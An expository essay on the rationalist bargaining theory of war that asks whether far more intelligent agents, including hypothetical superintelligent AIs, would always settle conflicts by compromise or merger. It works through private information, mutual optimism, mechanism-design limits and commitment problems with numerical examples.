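# Is War Caused by Stupidity? Whether Far More Intelligent Agents Would Settle Conflicts by Compromise and Merger

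## The question and the basic bargaining model

The bargaining theory of war is the branch of political science that studies why states fight when a negotiated settlement would have left both better off. It starts from the fact that fighting destroys things, so there is less to divide after a war than before it. Whatever border or treaty a war produces, the two sides could have agreed to the same terms at the start and kept what the war destroyed. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the theory its best-known form, and writers on conflict between AI systems have adopted his terminology.

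Because war is wasteful, one might conclude that it is a mistake more intelligent parties would avoid. If so, two superintelligences (minds, presumably artificial, that reason far better than the most capable people at nearly everything) would settle their disputes without war, however little they cared about each other. But if war can also break out between parties who reason perfectly well, greater intelligence would prevent only some wars, and the question is which ones would remain.

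### Where the claim comes from

The bluntest statement of the claim is a comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, under a June 2017 post titled *Self-modification as a game theory problem*. The commenter was answering a participant who argued that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war. That participant reasoned that each agent could send the other its source code to show what it wanted, but the code might be fake, and more advanced agents would make better fakes, so the safe course for each is to destroy the other. The commenter replied that war wastes resources and happens only because two agents hold different beliefs about how a war would go, so at least one of them holds a false belief that harms it. "Sufficiently rational agents will never go to war," the commenter wrote, because they will agree on the likely outcome and trade resources in that proportion.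 The commenter later sketched some procedures, including a simulated war whose result both sides would accept as binding, but relied mostly on an expectation that superintelligences will find a way to get what is in their mutual interest.

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, makes much the same argument through a story. People build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in Andromeda build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet in the middle. Alexander gives several reasons for them not to fight. Either might lose and be destroyed, arms use up resources that could have gone into paperclips, the winner might be too weak to face a third party, and a losing superintelligence might have some scorched-earth strategy that wrecks everything. Both also predict so well that they might know beforehand who would win and how, which would make the fighting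 "redundant and kind of stupid". Instead, they merge into one AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in proportion to each side's odds of victory, such as 60-40. This proposal is known as the values handshake. Wei Dai (2008) had suggested that AIs merge ten years earlier, in a mailing list post called *trade or merge?*, though his aim was to avoid the cost of trading. Alexander published his story on April Fools' Day and opens by remarking that on this day one can always say one was kidding, so it would be unfair to treat it as a rigorous argument.

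Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and his co-authors have also explored this idea in fiction. Their stories feature a world called dath ilan, whose people find war baffling, though not for moral reasons. They cannot see how anyone reasonably intelligent could miss that both sides would do better to sign an enforceable treaty and divide what the fighting would have used up. Some readers take the idea seriously and expect war to stop once people or machines are modestly smarter than people are now, whatever they disagree about.

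Each of these versions assumes something besides intelligence. Alexander's superintelligences trust each other and agree on the odds. Dath ilan has enforceable treaties. When a participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that agents who can talk may still betray each other, the commenter replied that the bar for "sufficiently rational" was quite high, and that agents who met it should be able to bind themselves in advance. That makes the claim much easier to defend, but if being "rational" includes the power to make binding promises, the claim no longer follows from better thinking. Another participant remarked that it isn't clear whether superintelligence brings the ability to commit.

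### What "stupid" can mean

People who call a war stupid may be criticizing how someone reasoned, what someone believed, or only how things turned out. The economist's notion of a rational agent helps separate these criticisms. A rational agent has consistent preferences and, given its evidence, picks the option it expects to serve them best. The preferences can be for anything, so an AI that wants only paperclips may be perfectly rational. Theorists represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to show what an agent prefers and how strongly. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability.

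Some wars result from bad reasoning. A government may forget to count the costs of a long campaign, or believe its own speeches about the courage of its soldiers. The historian Geoffrey Blainey traced the optimism of warring nations to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Fearon adds that two general staffs with the same facts about weapons and tactics may still reach different forecasts because the problem is too complicated for them. Greater intelligence should prevent these mistakes, almost by definition.

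Mistaken beliefs are different, because an agent can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion. A state that has never heard of its rival's new missile may overrate its chances without making any error in reasoning. So the LessWrong commenter was too quick to infer "at least one side is not rational enough" from "at least one side is wrong". Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, holds that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, their information must differ. This also requires that they start from the same prior probabilities, the ones they held before seeing any evidence. More intelligent agents would learn more from the evidence they have. It is much less clear that they would discover what the other side hides, because the other side would also be better at hiding it.

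Two sides can also each choose well and still end up with an outcome that is bad for both. Suppose two states hold equal halves of something worth 100, and either could launch a surprise attack. If neither attacks, each keeps 50. If only one attacks, the attacker ends up with 70 and the victim with 10. If both attack, each ends up with 30. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other does, since 70 beats 50 and 30 beats 10. So both attack, and each gets 30 instead of 50. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma and the pair of attacks an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no side gains by changing its strategy alone.

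Neither state in that example misjudged anything, so more intelligent states would only reach the same result sooner. To avoid war, they would need different payoffs, for instance because each had made a promise not to attack that it could not break. Whether greater intelligence would make such promises possible is a separate question.

### Fearon's puzzle

Fearon asks why wars recur even though they are costly, and he sorts the explanations into three groups. First, leaders may be irrational, with biases that make them neglect the costs of war or misunderstand how their own actions will lead to it. Second, they may be rational but enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Third, they may weigh all the costs and risks and still end up fighting. His article focuses on the third explanation and sets aside the second, though he thought it very important in practice.

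More intelligence bears directly on the problem of irrational leaders but does little about leaders who escape the costs of war. A comment on another LessWrong post, *AI prediction services and risks of war*, describes a dictator who goes to war to prevent dissent at home and who can turn even a defeat into a rallying cry. An excellent forecast that he will lose would not stop him, because he isn't making a mistake, at least not about his own interests.

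It is puzzling that leaders who weigh everything still fight, because war is what Fearon calls inefficient *ex post*, or after the event. As long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have done better to reach the same final result without fighting. This is true of small wars and of wars that the winner is glad to have fought. To explain a war, one therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a deal that each would have preferred, not just that war looked attractive.

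He thinks several respectable explanations fail this test. The political theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that wars occur because no government stands over states to prevent them. Fearon grants that nothing stops states from using force, but this doesn't explain why they would want to use it if force is costly however things turn out. The flaw in another common explanation, that each side expects the benefits of war to exceed the costs, is harder to see and takes a little arithmetic to show.

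### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it and B has a 40% chance, and the war costs each side 10 whoever wins. A side's war payoff is its expected value from fighting, which is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus its costs. This is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 for A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 for B.

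A therefore prefers any peaceful share above 50 to war. B prefers any share above 30, so it prefers any division that leaves A with less than 70. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both prefer to fighting, which are those that give A between 50 and 70. Both war payoffs are positive, so each side expects the benefits of war to exceed the costs. Yet neither should fight, because a division inside the range gives both of them more.

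The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let the prize be 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the value that fighting would destroy for A and B. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. If A gets a peaceful share *x*, A prefers peace when *x* > *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace when 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *b*, or *x* < *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer peace when *x* is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, a range cut off where it would give one side more than the whole prize. Before any such cut, its width is *a* + *b*, the total value the war would destroy. As long as fighting destroys something, the range cannot be empty.

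| A's chance of winning | Cost to A | Cost to B | A's war payoff | B's war payoff | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 59 | 39 | 59 to 61 |
| 60% | 2 | 30 | 58 | 10 | 58 to 90 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 80 to 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 90 | −10 | 90 to 100 |

A change in relative strength shifts the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, while greater losses from fighting widen it. Fairness plays no part in the model. A weak side gets a poor settlement because it would do even worse in a war. As Fearon notes, the losses are measured relative to the value of what is at stake. If two states care enormously about a province, the same number of deaths will matter less to them than if they hardly wanted it, so their range will be narrower.

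The 60-40 merger in Alexander's remark fits a situation in which both sides know the odds but not the result. If both sides know that A would win, they have no 60-40 odds to base a split on, and B can hope for at most 10. That foresight makes fighting redundant, but the settlement that replaces it is close to a surrender.

The LessWrong commenter's rule, that the sides should divide things in proportion to their odds of winning, always passes the test. Erdil, in *why war*, gives a short proof for a version of the model in which the war destroys part of the prize and the winner takes what is left. Unless a side likes risk, a certain 60% of the prize is at least as good for it as a 60% chance of the whole, which is better than a 60% chance of what the war leaves. So it prefers the certain share to war, and the same argument works for the other side with its 40%.

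But proportional division is only one of many points in the range. If A would lose only 2 from war and B would lose 30, A has good reason to hold out for more than 60, and the model doesn't determine which division they will reach. The LessWrong commenter acknowledged this, calling bargaining between AIs a very hard problem about which we know almost nothing. Bargaining can also fail even when there are deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that in the original example A irrevocably commits to demanding 65 at the same moment that B irrevocably commits to demanding 45. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than war, but together they add up to 110 and there is only 100 to divide. These incompatible commitments lead the two sides to fight.

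### Assumptions behind the result

The derivation assumes that the sides can divide the prize however they like. A participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that the "resource" might be one agent's head on a plate. Similarly, only one prince can sit on a throne. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could in principle make war rational but doubts that they often do. Most disputes have many parts, and sides can pay each other or trade one issue against another; the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Failing that, they can draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. In the example above, a lottery giving A a 60% chance of the whole prize would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, ten more to each than the war. When a dispute over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, presumably nobody proposed that the two candidates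 take turns. Fearon argues that custom and domestic politics ruled this out, rather than anything inherent in thrones.

The sides' attitudes to risk also matter. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100 or nothing, while a risk-averse agent prefers the sure 50. Risk aversion makes peace easier. If each side's utility is the square root of its share, A's 60% chance of 100 has an expected utility of 6, the same as a sure share of 36, and B's 40% chance is worth a sure 16. Both sides then prefer any division that gives A between 36 and 84 to war, even a war without costs. If utility is instead the square of the share, both sides are risk-loving. A would want about 77 to give up its gamble and B about 63, so no division of 100 satisfies both, and small costs of fighting would not close the gap. Fearon compares a risk-loving leader to a compulsive gambler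 and thinks that few have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. It is less clear whether risk-loving machines would also be rare, because the definition of a rational agent does not specify the shape of its utility function.

The bargaining range can also shrink to nothing if a side enjoys fighting or the other's suffering, because its cost *a* may then be negative.

The sides in the example agree that A's chance of winning is 60%, but disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal. In Fearon's illustration, two parties are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If both think the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each, and any split between $31 and $69 suits both. If each is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split suits both. This is mutual optimism, where both sides expect to do well and their estimates cannot both be right. A little mutual optimism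 still leaves room for a deal. With a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, the two sides' estimates of their own chances can add up to almost 120% before the last acceptable deal disappears. As Fearon points out, rational sides would also know that there is only one true probability, and hence that some deal must be better than war for both, although they may not be able to find it.

Erdil treats the model as a proof that war can be a rational choice only if one of the model's features fails. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* argues similarly that, apart from an implausible edge case, artificial agents that maximise expected value can end up with a wasteful outcome only under one of a few conditions. Its list of conditions builds on Fearon's. Fearon thought that two failures explained nearly all war between rational leaders who each act for a whole state.

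One failure is private information, what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. Verifiable disclosure, in which a side reveals the information in a form the other can check, would remove it, but a side that gains by looking strong has a reason to bluff, and a side with a secret weapon has a reason to keep quiet. The other failure is the commitment problem, in which a deal better for both fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. Either state can reject a settlement at any stage by going to war, so a division must be better than war for both sides next year as well as today. Suppose both foresee a power shift, a change over time in who would win, that raises A's chance from 60% to 80%. The range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war moves from 50–70 to 70–90. A treaty that gives A 60 suits both sides now, but both know when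 they sign it that A will later want to break it.

Defenders of the claim that superintelligences would not fight expect them to avoid both failures by means that states lack, such as conditional commitments, which are promises that bind one side only if the other binds itself in a stated way. The participant in the LessWrong discussion who brought up Fearon worried that if agents know so little about each other that they would sometimes fight rather than bargain, they may also know too little to promise each other an exchange of information first. The participant called this an amateur's hunch and suggested writing down a game in which such a promise is an opening move, then solving it to see whether war can still occur.

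## Theory: how hidden information leads rational sides to fight

Private information can lead to war even between two sides that reason perfectly. In the earlier example, A and B disputed a prize worth 100, A had a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost A 10. In this version, those numbers stay the same, but B's cost is either 5 or 25, and only B knows which.

B's war payoff is then 35 if its cost is 5 and 15 if its cost is 25. Suppose A makes a single offer, and B accepts if the offer is at least its war payoff and fights otherwise. If A offers 35, B accepts at either cost, and A keeps 65. If A offers 15, B accepts only if its cost is 25, which leaves A with 85. If B's cost is 5, it fights, and A gets its war payoff of 50.

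A's better offer depends on the probability *q* it assigns to B's cost being 25. The low offer is worth 85*q* + 50(1 − *q*) to A, which is more than the 65 it gets from the high offer if *q* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. If A thinks the two costs are equally likely, the low offer is worth 67.5 on average, so A makes it, and half the time there is a war. Offers between 15 and 35 would be pointless, since they give more than necessary to a B that would accept 15 and too little to a B that wants 35.

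Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. A knows that an offer of 35 would keep the peace and leave it with 65, which is better than the 50 it would get from war. It offers less because it has a decent chance of getting a better deal. If B then fights, A will wish it had offered more, but the lower offer was still a good bet given what A knew. B hasn't made a mistake either, because with a cost of 5 it gets 35 by fighting and would have got 15 by accepting.

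Making A more intelligent would not change this arithmetic. The threshold changes with the costs of war. If war cost A 30 instead of 10, A would gamble only when *q* was above 64%, and if war cost A nothing, it would gamble whenever *q* was above 20%. Fearon finds the same pattern when A can seize any amount of territory and B must either accept this or fight. The more A takes, the higher the risk of war, and unless war would be quite costly for A, A does best by taking an amount that carries some risk.

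### Why talk does not help

A could simply ask B how much a war would harm it. Fearon asks why German leaders did not do this in 1914, when they misjudged whether Russia and Britain would fight if Austria attacked Serbia.

In the example, suppose A offers 35 to a B that says its cost is 5, and 15 to a B that says its cost is 25. Then B will say 5 whatever its true cost is. A can work this out, so it ignores the answer and makes the offer it would have made anyway. Fearon proves a general version of this. If B can announce anything without penalty, and A doesn't pick its offer at random, then A makes the same offer whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent.

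The Germans received an answer without asking. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. But three days earlier the German state secretary, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have issued the warning whether it meant to fight or was bluffing, so the Germans learned little from it, as more intelligent diplomats would also have understood.

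To be believed, B has to do something it would not want to do if war would hurt it badly. Fearon mentions building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad and making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. Several of these work because they make war more likely, and a state that would suffer badly in a war is less willing to take that risk. So a rational state may deliberately risk war to show that it is willing to fight, and this attempt to clear up the uncertainty can itself start the war.

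Strength is sometimes even harder to reveal than willingness to fight, because revealing it can reduce it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. His estimate was better informed, because the Japanese had excellent intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own. If the Russians had known this, they might have conceded more over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to take Japan's word for the quality of its army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have been less likely to succeed.

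This obstacle does not always arise. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives historical examples of soldiers and leaders who found ways to show credibly, and with little sacrifice, what their forces could do. More capable agents might extend these methods by letting each other check claims directly, and how far that could go is a question for the theory of verifiable disclosure.

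Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, show that when only one side has private information, longer negotiations are mostly no better at drawing it out than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Whatever equilibrium a negotiation reaches, and however many counteroffers and messages it allows, some ultimatum would have produced the same risk of war and the same division, provided that the bargaining itself adds no element of chance and doesn't change what each side would get from war. This is because all the types of B that settle must get the same terms, or those with worse terms would act like those with better. Types that expect more from war than from these terms fight, just as they would after an ultimatum. Fey and Kenkel also found no significant link between ultimatums and war in real crises, which fits their result, although many other things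 could hide a link.

### The dispute over mutual optimism

The best-known account of how hidden information causes war comes from Blainey, who wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon points out that such a disagreement isn't necessary for war. A and B in the example agree that A would win 60% of the time, and they still sometimes fight. Political scientists have argued for years about whether mutual optimism can cause a war between rational sides.

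The difficulty comes from a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) about two people who start with the same prior probabilities and then learn different things. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A puts its chance of winning at 70%. Then A's estimate would be 70% whatever it had learned privately, as long as that was consistent with what both sides know in common. The probability that A wins, given only the shared knowledge, is an average of these estimates, so it is also 70%. If B's estimate of A's chance is common knowledge too, the same argument shows that it equals this same probability, so the two estimates must match.

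Rational states can still disagree about who would win as long as their estimates are not common knowledge, and states try hard to keep their estimates secret. But going to war is a public act. If each side can see that the other is about to fight, each learns something about what the other believes.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, build their case on this observation and introduce it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own roll. If both agree to play, the higher roll wins 1 from the lower, and each player also pays a cost of less than 1/6. If either declines, nothing happens. Suppose Alice thinks only about her own die. With a 4, she would beat three of Bob's possible rolls and lose to two, so she expects a small gain. She therefore plays with a 4, 5 or 6, and Bob does the same.

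But if Bob plays only with a 4 or higher, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should decline to play with one. Bob can work this out too, so he will also decline with a 4. Once both play only with a 5 or 6, a 5 can at best tie, so they decline with a 5 as well. If both play only with a 6, they always tie and each pays the cost for nothing, so they never play.

| How far both players reason | Rolls they play with | How often they play |
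|---|---|---|
| Each considers only its own die | 4, 5, 6 | 1 in 4 |
| One step about the other's choice | 5, 6 | 1 in 9 |
| Two steps | 6 | 1 in 36 |
| Three steps | none | never |

This case is about as favourable as any to the claim that war is stupid. Both players have accurate private information and reason to be hopeful, and they fight only because they fail to think through what the other's willingness to fight means. Each further step of reasoning prevents some of the fights. Fey and Ramsay prove that the result holds for a class of games, even when players reason imperfectly in some ways, such as taking information at face value.

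However, the results of these games depend mostly on the assumptions that war occurs only if both sides choose it and that either side can always have a settlement instead. Fey and Ramsay chose these assumptions to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and they say that not every crisis satisfies them. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that these assumptions let one side impose peace on an opponent that would strictly prefer to fight. Poland could not refuse to be invaded in 1939 the way Bob can refuse to play dice with Alice.

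Slantchev and Tarar return to the ordinary model with a single offer, but hide one side's strength instead of its costs. For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the side receiving the offer has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and 40% if it is weak. The side making the offer can give up 60 to ensure peace, or offer 30 and face war if the other side is strong. It does better with the low offer if it thinks the chance that the other side is strong is below 60%. Slantchev and Tarar call it optimistic in that case, and call the other side optimistic if it is strong. Under these definitions, war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic.

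They are right that this is a coherent way for private information about strength to cause war, but they use "optimistic" in a rather weak sense. Suppose the side making the offer thinks a strong and a weak opponent equally likely. It then expects to win a war 45% of the time, which is worth 35 after costs, while the generous offer would give it 40 for certain. It counts as optimistic even though it expects less from war than from a safe settlement. It is taking the same gamble that A took in the first example, so Blainey's thesis holds here mainly because it has been reinterpreted as the risk-return trade-off.

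Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, later found that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is never necessary for war and sometimes not sufficient. One of their examples shows that inference can have the opposite effect from the one it has in the dice game. Two states each hold half of something worth 100, and each loses 10 in a war, whoever wins. Each state is equally likely to be one of three types. Two of the types are sound, and the third has a hidden weakness that gives a sound opponent a 65% chance of victory. All other matches are even. A sound state wins 55% of the time on average, so it expects 45 from war and would rather keep its 50. A weak state expects even less, so neither state is optimistic, whatever its type.

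Yet there is an equilibrium in which every sound state attacks. If a sound state believes that other sound states will attack whatever it does, its own decision matters only when it faces a weak one. Against a weak opponent it expects 65 − 10 = 55, which is more than 50, so it attacks. War then breaks out unless both states are weak, so it happens eight times in nine. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, and every type does better in it. States that could talk beforehand about which equilibrium to expect would have good reason to settle on the peaceful one, so intelligence may help here after all. But it would have to help by making them better at coordinating, because in this example a sound state attacks as a result of reasoning correctly about what its opponent's restraint implies.

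### Whether any procedure can guarantee peace

All these results depend on who may make offers, who may refuse and who moves first. Someone who thinks superintelligences would not fight could reasonably reply that they would invent better bargaining procedures than political scientists have. Answering this objection requires a result that covers procedures nobody has thought of yet.

*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) uses the revelation principle, a tool from economics, to obtain a result that covers every bargaining procedure. For any procedure in which both sides follow their best strategies, we can imagine a mediator who hears privately from each side what it knows, then carries out whatever the procedure would have led to. If a weak state could gain by telling the mediator it was strong, it could also have gained by acting like a strong state in the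 original procedure, so its strategy there wouldn't have been its best. Both sides therefore report honestly, and the outcome is the same as before. So proving that no such mediator could guarantee peace also proves that no procedure could.

Fey and Ramsay require every settlement to be voluntary, so either side can go to war instead of accepting it. A side can even change its mind after learning something about its opponent from the terms offered.

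If the only uncertainty is about costs, some procedures do guarantee peace. In the example at the start of this section, an arbitrator could propose 60 for A and 40 for B, in line with the known odds. This is the LessWrong commenter's proportional rule. A would accept, and so would B, whether its cost was 5 or 25. But A may not agree to use the rule. If A can make the only offer, it can get 65 for certain, or 67.5 on average by risking war, both more than the 60 it would get from the arbitrator.

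A procedure that guarantees peace also can't reward a side for being more willing to fight. Suppose a mediator gave B 35 if it reported a cost of 5 and 25 if it reported a cost of 25. Then B would always report 5. The mediator could keep B honest by letting war break out half of the time after a report of 5. If B's cost were really 25, lying would then give it an even chance of 35 from a settlement or 15 from war. That averages 25, the same as B gets by telling the truth. Fey and Ramsay prove in general that a side's expected payoff can vary with its cost only if there is some chance of war.

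Uncertainty about strength is worse. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. A strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time, and evenly matched sides each win 50% of the time. A strong side therefore expects to win 70% of the time, so its expected payoff from war is 70 minus its cost.

If some procedure made peace certain, claiming to be strong would carry no risk. If strong types then expected a larger share than weak types, every weak type would claim to be strong, so both types of a given side must expect the same share. The two sides' shares add up to 100, so at least one side expects 50 or less. If that side is strong, it could go to war instead and expect 70 minus its losses from fighting. It would fight unless those losses were at least 20, so the procedure can't guarantee peace when they are smaller.

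An uneven split can help if the two sides have different costs, but the shares still can't total more than 100. To guarantee peace, each side's share must be at least 70 minus its own cost, so the two shares together must be at least 140 minus the total cost of war. So no procedure can guarantee peace if war would cost the two sides less than 40 in total. If it would cost them 40 or more, a fixed division that ignores all claims about strength can guarantee peace. An outsider could also cover any shortfall by paying the sides to keep the peace. With costs of 5 each, the outsider would have to add 30.

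I find it striking that the two sides in this result can't rule out war even though they know so much. They know that some deal would be better for both than war, whatever their strengths turn out to be. An even split would do if both are strong or both are weak, and a 90 to 10 split in favor of the stronger side would do if one is strong and the other weak. They also reason without error and may use any procedure they can devise. War remains possible because the right deal depends on how strong each side is, and each would misreport its own strength. The result doesn't establish how likely war is, and a clever procedure might make it rare. The sides might also be able to rule out war by changing the assumptions, for instance by making strength checkable or giving up the right to walk away.

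### What better foresight would change

In Alexander's story, the two superintelligences avoid war because they predict so well. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, explains why this should help and why it might not be enough. Suppose both sides know that B has just bought better aircraft. B's war payoff rises, A raises its offer to match, and they are no more likely to fight than before. Anything the sides can foresee goes into the terms of the bargain, so only what they can't foresee can cause a war. Gartzke compares a state making an offer to an archer who allows for wind and distance as well as possible but still misses slightly each time.

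So better foresight should make war rarer by leaving less to chance. Gartzke originally argued that crises with the necessary uncertainty would end in war about half the time, but *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected the calculation. In its example, the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and war costs A 20. B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 up to some maximum. A chooses the share to demand for itself, taking into account its own cost of war if B refuses. The corrected formulas give the following results.

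| Highest cost B might have | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | 30% |
| 40 | 60 | 25% |
| 30 | 55 | 17% |
| 20 | 50 | 0% |

War can disappear even if A doesn't know B's cost exactly. Once the highest cost B might have falls to 20, demanding more from B is no longer worth the risk of war.

Better information can also raise the risk of war. In the example where B's cost is 5 or 25, suppose A puts the chance of the higher cost at 40%. That is below the threshold of 3/7, so A makes the safe offer and there is no war. Now suppose A gets better spies, whose report raises its estimate to 60% half the time and lowers it to 20% the other half. When the estimate rises, A makes the low offer, and B fights 40% of the time. The overall risk of war rises from zero to 20%, but A still benefits from the spies because its average payoff rises from 65 to 68. If the spies could find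 out B's cost for certain, the risk would return to zero. For an agent that predicts its rivals better than any government can, but not perfectly, further improvement might therefore raise the risk of war or lower it.

Agents might also come to know their own wants better. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a confrontation in which each side privately estimates how much it would gain by prevailing and decides how far to escalate before giving in. If a disaster strikes before either gives in, both get nothing. When the two sides start out alike, more accurate estimates on both sides make a peaceful ending more likely. A side that learns it has little to gain gives in sooner, while a side that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The first effect outweighs the second because the confrontation ends as soon as either side gives in.

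Their equilibrium formula gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose that giving in is worth 1 and prevailing is worth 1 plus the estimated gain. If poor information leaves each side's estimate equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the chance of a peaceful ending is about 84%. If better information spreads the estimates evenly from 0 to 1, with the same average, the chance rises to about 87%. Higher stakes have a larger effect in the opposite direction in this example, since estimates between 1 and 2 lower the chance to about 62%.

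When the two sides are alike, a small improvement in one side's self-knowledge helps about half as much as the same improvement in both. If the sides already differ, a small improvement on one side can make disaster more likely. This could matter if one agent becomes more capable before its rival does. But the sides in Sorokin and Winter's model can only hold out or give in. They can't make offers or divide anything, so the model doesn't show how self-knowledge would affect bargaining over a compromise.

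So far, this section has taken the uncertainty as given. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) gives a reason to think that intelligent agents would keep creating more of it rather than eliminate it over time. In its models, two states begin with no secrets. Each decides how much to invest in its military, then they bargain, and if bargaining fails they fight with what they have built. Meirowitz and Sartori show that in a large class of such models, the states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about how much they have built, even though this creates a risk of war.

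Suppose B were certain that A had built a large army and always offered A enough to keep it from fighting. A could then secretly build a smaller one, save the money and collect the same offer. But if B expected a small army and offered little, A might do better to secretly build a large one and fight. A therefore does best to vary its choice unpredictably. If A sets the size of its army by a random draw and hides the result, B can know everything about how A reasons and still not know what A has built, so being better at prediction wouldn't remove B's uncertainty. Meirowitz and Sartori suggest that this helps explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about which of them is stronger.

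## Theory: wars that full information does not prevent

Suppose each side knows the other's strength, costs and aims, and both agree on the odds of winning any war they might fight, now or later. They may still fight if those odds are about to change, because the side gaining strength can't credibly promise to keep a deal once it is stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argues that political scientists neglected such wars because most of their models assumed that fully informed states would always settle.

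### A promise that will not last

Suppose two sides have a pie worth 1 to divide today and another worth 1 to divide tomorrow. One side is declining. It has an 80% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance of winning one tomorrow. War destroys a tenth of whatever the sides have yet to divide, and the winner takes the rest. A war today therefore decides who gets both pies, and is worth 0.8 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.44 to the declining side and 0.36 to the rising side.

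Both sides would rather split the two pies 1.5 to 0.5 than fight. The declining side could, for instance, take all of today's pie and half of tomorrow's. But tomorrow the rising side will have a 70% chance of winning a war over the remaining pie. Its war payoff will be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so it will refuse to settle for 0.5. If the rising side makes the offers, it will leave the declining side only 0.27, which is what that side would get by fighting. Even if the declining side gets the better of tomorrow's bargaining, it can't get more than 0.37, since the rising side will insist on its 0.63. So even with all of today's pie, the declining side gets at most 1.37 from peace. That is less than the 1.44 it expects from attacking today, so it attacks.

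| Outcome | Declining side | Rising side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.44 | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| A split that both prefer to war today | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Peace, if the rising side makes tomorrow's offer | at most 1.27 | at least 0.73 | 2.00 |
| Peace, if the declining side makes tomorrow's offer | at most 1.37 | at least 0.63 | 2.00 |

Neither side has made a mistake. The rising side would commit to the 1.5 to 0.5 split if it could, since the split gives it more than the 0.36 it gets from war, but it has no way to do so. Political scientists call the declining side's attack a preventive war. As Fearon points out, the declining side fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect its rival to attack.

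### How large the shift must be

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) be what the rising and declining sides can each secure by fighting at time *t*, and let *B* be the value of everything they have yet to divide. The discount factor *δ* is the weight they give to a benefit that comes one period later. Bargaining must break down if

*δM*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

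The left side of the condition is the growth in what the rising side can secure by fighting, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. The condition follows because the rising side can offer all of today's pie but can credibly promise only the part of future pies that it couldn't take back by force. If that adds up to less than the declining side's war payoff, no credible offer will keep the peace. In the example, with *δ* equal to 1, the left side is 0.63 − 0.36 = 0.27 and the right side is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so there is war.

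A smaller shift would allow a deal. If the declining side still had at least a 38% chance of winning tomorrow, and could make tomorrow's offer, it would have no reason to attack. But smaller shifts can cause war when the sides have a long future to divide, because one day's pie is little compensation for a permanent loss of strength. If the pies keep coming forever, both sides are very patient, and war destroys a tenth of the benefits, a single sudden drop of more than 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to cause war.

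### Foresight as a cause of war

If the declining side in the two-pie example doesn't see the change coming, it expects its 80% chance to last and accepts 0.8 of each pie. Tomorrow the rising side reopens the bargain and leaves it with 0.37 at most. The declining side ends up with no more than 1.17 in total, less than the 1.44 it could have had by attacking. But there is no war, so the two sides together have the full 2 instead of 1.8.

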